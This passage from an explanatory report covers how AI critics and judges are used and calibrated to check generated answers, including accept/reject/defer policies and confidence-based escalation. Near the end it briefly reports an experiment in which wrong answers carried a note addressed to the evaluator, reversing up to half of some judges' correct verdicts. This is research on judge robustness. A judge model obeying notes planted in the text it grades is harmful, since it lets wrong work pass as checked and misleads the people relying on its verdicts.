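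A pilot of 100 answers can still detect a reviser that does serious harm. If the reviser broke right answers at the rate GPT-5.5 did on Opus's drafts, it would break about 12 of the 95 right answers. If it also fixed 2 wrong ones, p would be 0.013.

### When a flag is worth checking

Once a critic is in use, somebody has to decide what to do about each flag. If a false alarm costs only the time spent checking it, the formula from Trębacz and colleagues reduces to a simpler rule. Let p be the probability that the flag is real, L the cost of an uncaught error and K the cost of a stronger check. A check that finds every real error pays when

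p × L > K.

If the check finds only some of the real errors, L should be multiplied by the share it finds.

When the generator is 95% accurate, the earlier critic, which catches 60% of errors and falsely flags 20% of right answers, raises 220 flags per 1,000 answers. Only 30 of those flags mark real errors, a precision of 14%. A reviewer has to examine about seven flags to find one error, which takes about 73 minutes at ten minutes per flag.

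Of the 780 answers without a flag, 20 (2.6%) are wrong. The table shows the average time saved by a ten-minute check, before subtracting the ten minutes.

| Cost of an uncaught error | Saved by checking a flagged answer | Saved by checking an unflagged answer | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 minutes | 1.5 minutes | Check nothing |
| 3 hours | 25 minutes | 5 minutes | Check flagged answers |
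| 100 hours | 13.6 hours | 2.6 hours | Check everything |

The critic's flags are useful for deciding which answers to check only when the time lost to an error is between about 73 minutes and 6.5 hours. Below that range, even flagged answers aren't worth checking, and above it, every answer is worth checking whether or not it was flagged.

The critic is still useful if the reviewers don't have time to check everything. In 20 hours they can check 120 answers, and they would find about 16 errors if all 120 were flagged, compared with about 6 if they picked the answers at random.

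The overall precision is also too crude if some kinds of flag are more reliable than others. In the invented batch of proofs used earlier, 40% of the critic's arithmetic objections were real, compared with 10% of its objections about misused rules. A ten-minute check of an arithmetic objection would be worthwhile if a missed error would waste more than 25 minutes, but for an objection about a misused rule the threshold rises to 100 minutes.

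### Accepting, rejecting or deferring

A critic can also give each answer a score, w, as its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, study how to combine such a score with a stronger check. Their policies use the score to accept the answer, reject it, or defer to the stronger check. They measure three things:

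- incorrect acceptance, the share of wrong answers that the policy accepts without the stronger check
- incorrect rejection, the share of right answers that it rejects without the stronger check
- the share of all answers that it sends to the stronger check

Deferring never counts as an error, because the paper treats the stronger check as always right. A tired human reviewer won't meet that standard.

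The main theorem assumes that the score is calibrated, meaning that 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are right, and so on for every score. Under this assumption, some best policy has two thresholds. It rejects answers below the lower one, accepts answers above the higher one and defers in between. The proof compares the expected costs of the three actions. If rejecting a right answer costs M, then

accept: (1 − w) × L

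reject: w × M

defer: K.

Suppose an uncaught error loses 400 minutes, a wrongly rejected answer loses 40 and a check takes 10. For an answer scored 0.9, accepting loses 40 minutes on average, rejecting loses 36 and checking takes 10, so the policy sends the answer for a check. It accepts only answers scored above 0.975 and rejects only those scored below 0.25.

Calibration alone doesn't make a critic useful. A critic that gives 0.95 to every answer from a 95% accurate generator is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate correct answers from wrong ones. To reduce the number of answers that need checking, a critic must also give many scores near 0 or 1, which Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness.

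They also provide an algorithm that doesn't assume calibration. The user sets limits on the two error rates, and the algorithm adjusts its thresholds whenever the stronger check returns a result. It also sends a small random share of confidently scored answers to the stronger check. Otherwise it could accept nearly everything, and its mistakes would go undetected.

The paper proves that, with high probability, each error rate stays within its limit plus a margin that shrinks as answers accumulate. The margin can be very large for a strong generator. Suppose the algorithm handles 10,000 answers from a 95% accurate generator and randomly checks 10% of the confident ones. Only 500 answers are wrong, so with a step size of 0.05, which some of the experiments used, the 95% guarantee allows the rate of incorrect acceptances to exceed its limit by about 53 percentage points. Cutting the margin to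 5 points would take about 700,000 answers. These margins are worst cases, and in the experiments the error rates settled close to their limits.

In those experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and DeepSeek-Chat scored them. If the policy rejected an answer, GPT-4o-mini tried again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The paper doesn't report DeepSeek-Chat's own accuracy, and DeepSeek-Chat may well be the stronger model.

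| Task | Scores only | Scores with some stronger checks | Stronger check every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 sudoku | 33.6% | 43.1%, with 2.87 checks per puzzle | 44.2%, with 5.32 checks |
| Hardest mathematics problems | Not given as a figure | 60%, with 2 checks per problem | 63.5%, with 2.8 checks |

On sudoku, the policy used 46% fewer checks and lost about one point of accuracy. The saving was smaller on the hard mathematics problems, where scores averaged 0.64 for right answers and 0.26 for wrong ones, compared with 0.90 and 0.33 on easier problems. A weaker critic of a strong generator is likely to face the harder case. The stronger checks also had access to the correct answers, which a reviewer wouldn't have in practice.

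### Letting a cheap judge decide when it is confident

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a simpler rule with two actions. JEV is the paid judge model from TypeSafe AI that appeared in Zhang and Shrestha's comparison. It returns a probability for each possible verdict, without an explanation. JEV reads a pair of answers in both orders and picks the better one. The rule accepts that verdict if JEV's average probability for it reaches a threshold. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive judge, decides without seeing JEV's verdict.

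The researchers all work at Carnegie Mellon University. They acknowledge funding from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a university centre, and free use of OpenAI's models, which include GPT-6. They mention no support from TypeSafe.

| Test | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Combined | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, mostly ordinary preferences (1,340 pairs) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
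| JudgeBench, difficult correctness (270 pairs) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| Live test on two new sets (570 pairs) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The combination of JEV and GPT-6 was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone across RewardBench and JudgeBench, at 41% of the cost. But most of those pairs were easy for JEV. Where correctness was hard to judge, the system sent about two thirds or more of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter to a third of the cost.

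The study compares JEV with other judges, not with the models that wrote the answers, so it doesn't measure the capability gap between JEV and a generator. The pairs also set a baseline that is easier to beat than the one set by single answers from a strong generator. If a generator is 95% accurate, accepting every answer is right 95% of the time, and the judge has to find the 5% that are wrong.

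Li and colleagues chose each threshold from about 100 labelled pairs, and the reliability of the result depended heavily on the rule they used. One rule was to take the cheapest threshold that scored no more than 2 points below GPT-6 on those pairs. In simulations, policies chosen this way scored more than 2 points below GPT-6 on other pairs about 45% of the time. A stricter rule, which required the lower 95% confidence bound to stay within 2 points, cut that risk to about 5%. For example, a threshold of 0.9 scored exactly 2 points below GPT-6 on one set of 100 pairs, but the lower bound was 4.3 points below, so the stricter rule gave a threshold of 0.95.

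Other tests of this approach gave mixed results. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) paired similar cheap models with Claude Opus 5.5 as the stronger judge. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, the combination matched Opus while sending it 17% of the items. On JudgeBench, it sent 60% and still scored 2 points lower than Opus. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), an open model's confidence was so rarely high that the selected thresholds sent 92% to 100% of items to the stronger judge.

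Confidence also can't reveal errors that both judges share. Li and colleagues cite Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), in which other cheap judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. Combining the judges saved money but barely improved accuracy over the best single judge.

### Calibration and a new generator

A common way to measure calibration is to sort verdicts into ten groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Subramanian reports an average gap of 1.9 points for a newer version of JEV and 8.7 for Opus 5.5, although Opus was the more accurate judge.

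A model may be well calibrated on one task and badly on another. When Li and colleagues had JEV check general responses for false statements without reference text, its average confidence was 91%, but it agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time. No confidence threshold would have separated its correct verdicts from its errors.

Replacing the generator can ruin calibration even if the critic and the questions stay the same. Suppose a critic's scores were calibrated for a generator that was 60% accurate, and the new generator is 95% accurate. The odds that an answer is right, before anyone reads its score, rise from 1.5 to 19. If the distribution of scores among right answers stays the same, and so does the distribution among wrong answers, the odds at every score rise by a factor of 19/1.5, or about 12.7. An answer scored 0.25 is now right 81% of the time, but the policy in the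 earlier example would reject it without a check.

The new generator's wrong answers will probably also look more convincing, as Zhou and colleagues found, and so get higher scores. The old upper threshold would then accept a larger share of them. Keeping the old thresholds could also mean rejecting too many right answers.

Li and colleagues didn't directly test a change of generator. The nearest comparison is on JudgeBench, where JEV picked the better answer in 81.3% of pairs that GPT-4o wrote and 70.9% of pairs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote. Most of the questions differed between the two sets of pairs, so the generator may not explain the whole gap.

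A team should therefore label new answers and set the thresholds again whenever it changes the generator, the critic or either prompt. About 100 labels were enough for Li and colleagues because JEV made roughly 10 to 25 errors per 100 pairs. But 100 randomly chosen answers from a 95% accurate generator contain about 5 wrong ones, which is too few to set a threshold for accepting answers.

The new generator's text may also influence the critic directly. Subramanian edited wrong answers to include a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed 23.3% of JEV's correct verdicts, 49.0% of the most vulnerable model's and none of the most robust model's.

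### Signs that a running critic is failing

The number of flags is a poor indicator of a critic's precision. If the generator's error rate falls from 10% to 5% and the critic doesn't change, the share of answers it flags only falls from 24% to 22%, but its precision drops from 25% to 14%. To notice that drop, the team has to record what each check found.

If a growing share of flags are false, the critic may have become worse or the generator may have become better. To tell which, the team can check a random sample of all answers and calculate the share of correct answers that the critic flagged. If that false-alarm rate has risen, the critic or the kind of question has changed. If it hasn't, the generator may be making fewer errors, and the team can use the cost rule to decide whether the flags are still worth reading. The random sample also reveals errors that the critic missed.

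Over time, more of the critiques may also concern trivial errors. A critic's precision might hold steady because it reports real but harmless notation slips, even as it misses wrong conclusions. Reviewers can help reveal this by sorting a monthly sample of critiques by type and severity and comparing it with the errors people found without the critic. A more direct test is to mix a few answers with known serious errors into the ordinary ones and see whether the critic reports those errors.

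The last sign is that nobody acts on the flags. Reviewers who used to spend ten minutes on a flag may start closing them in thirty seconds, which may be right if most flags are false. But the team shouldn't count every dismissed flag as a false alarm, because some may be real errors, and miscounting them makes the critic look worse than it is and gives people another reason to ignore it. A second reviewer can examine a sample of dismissed flags. If real errors are about as common in the sample as among all flags, the reviewers are no longer telling real errors from false alarms, and the system is passing unchecked answers as checked.
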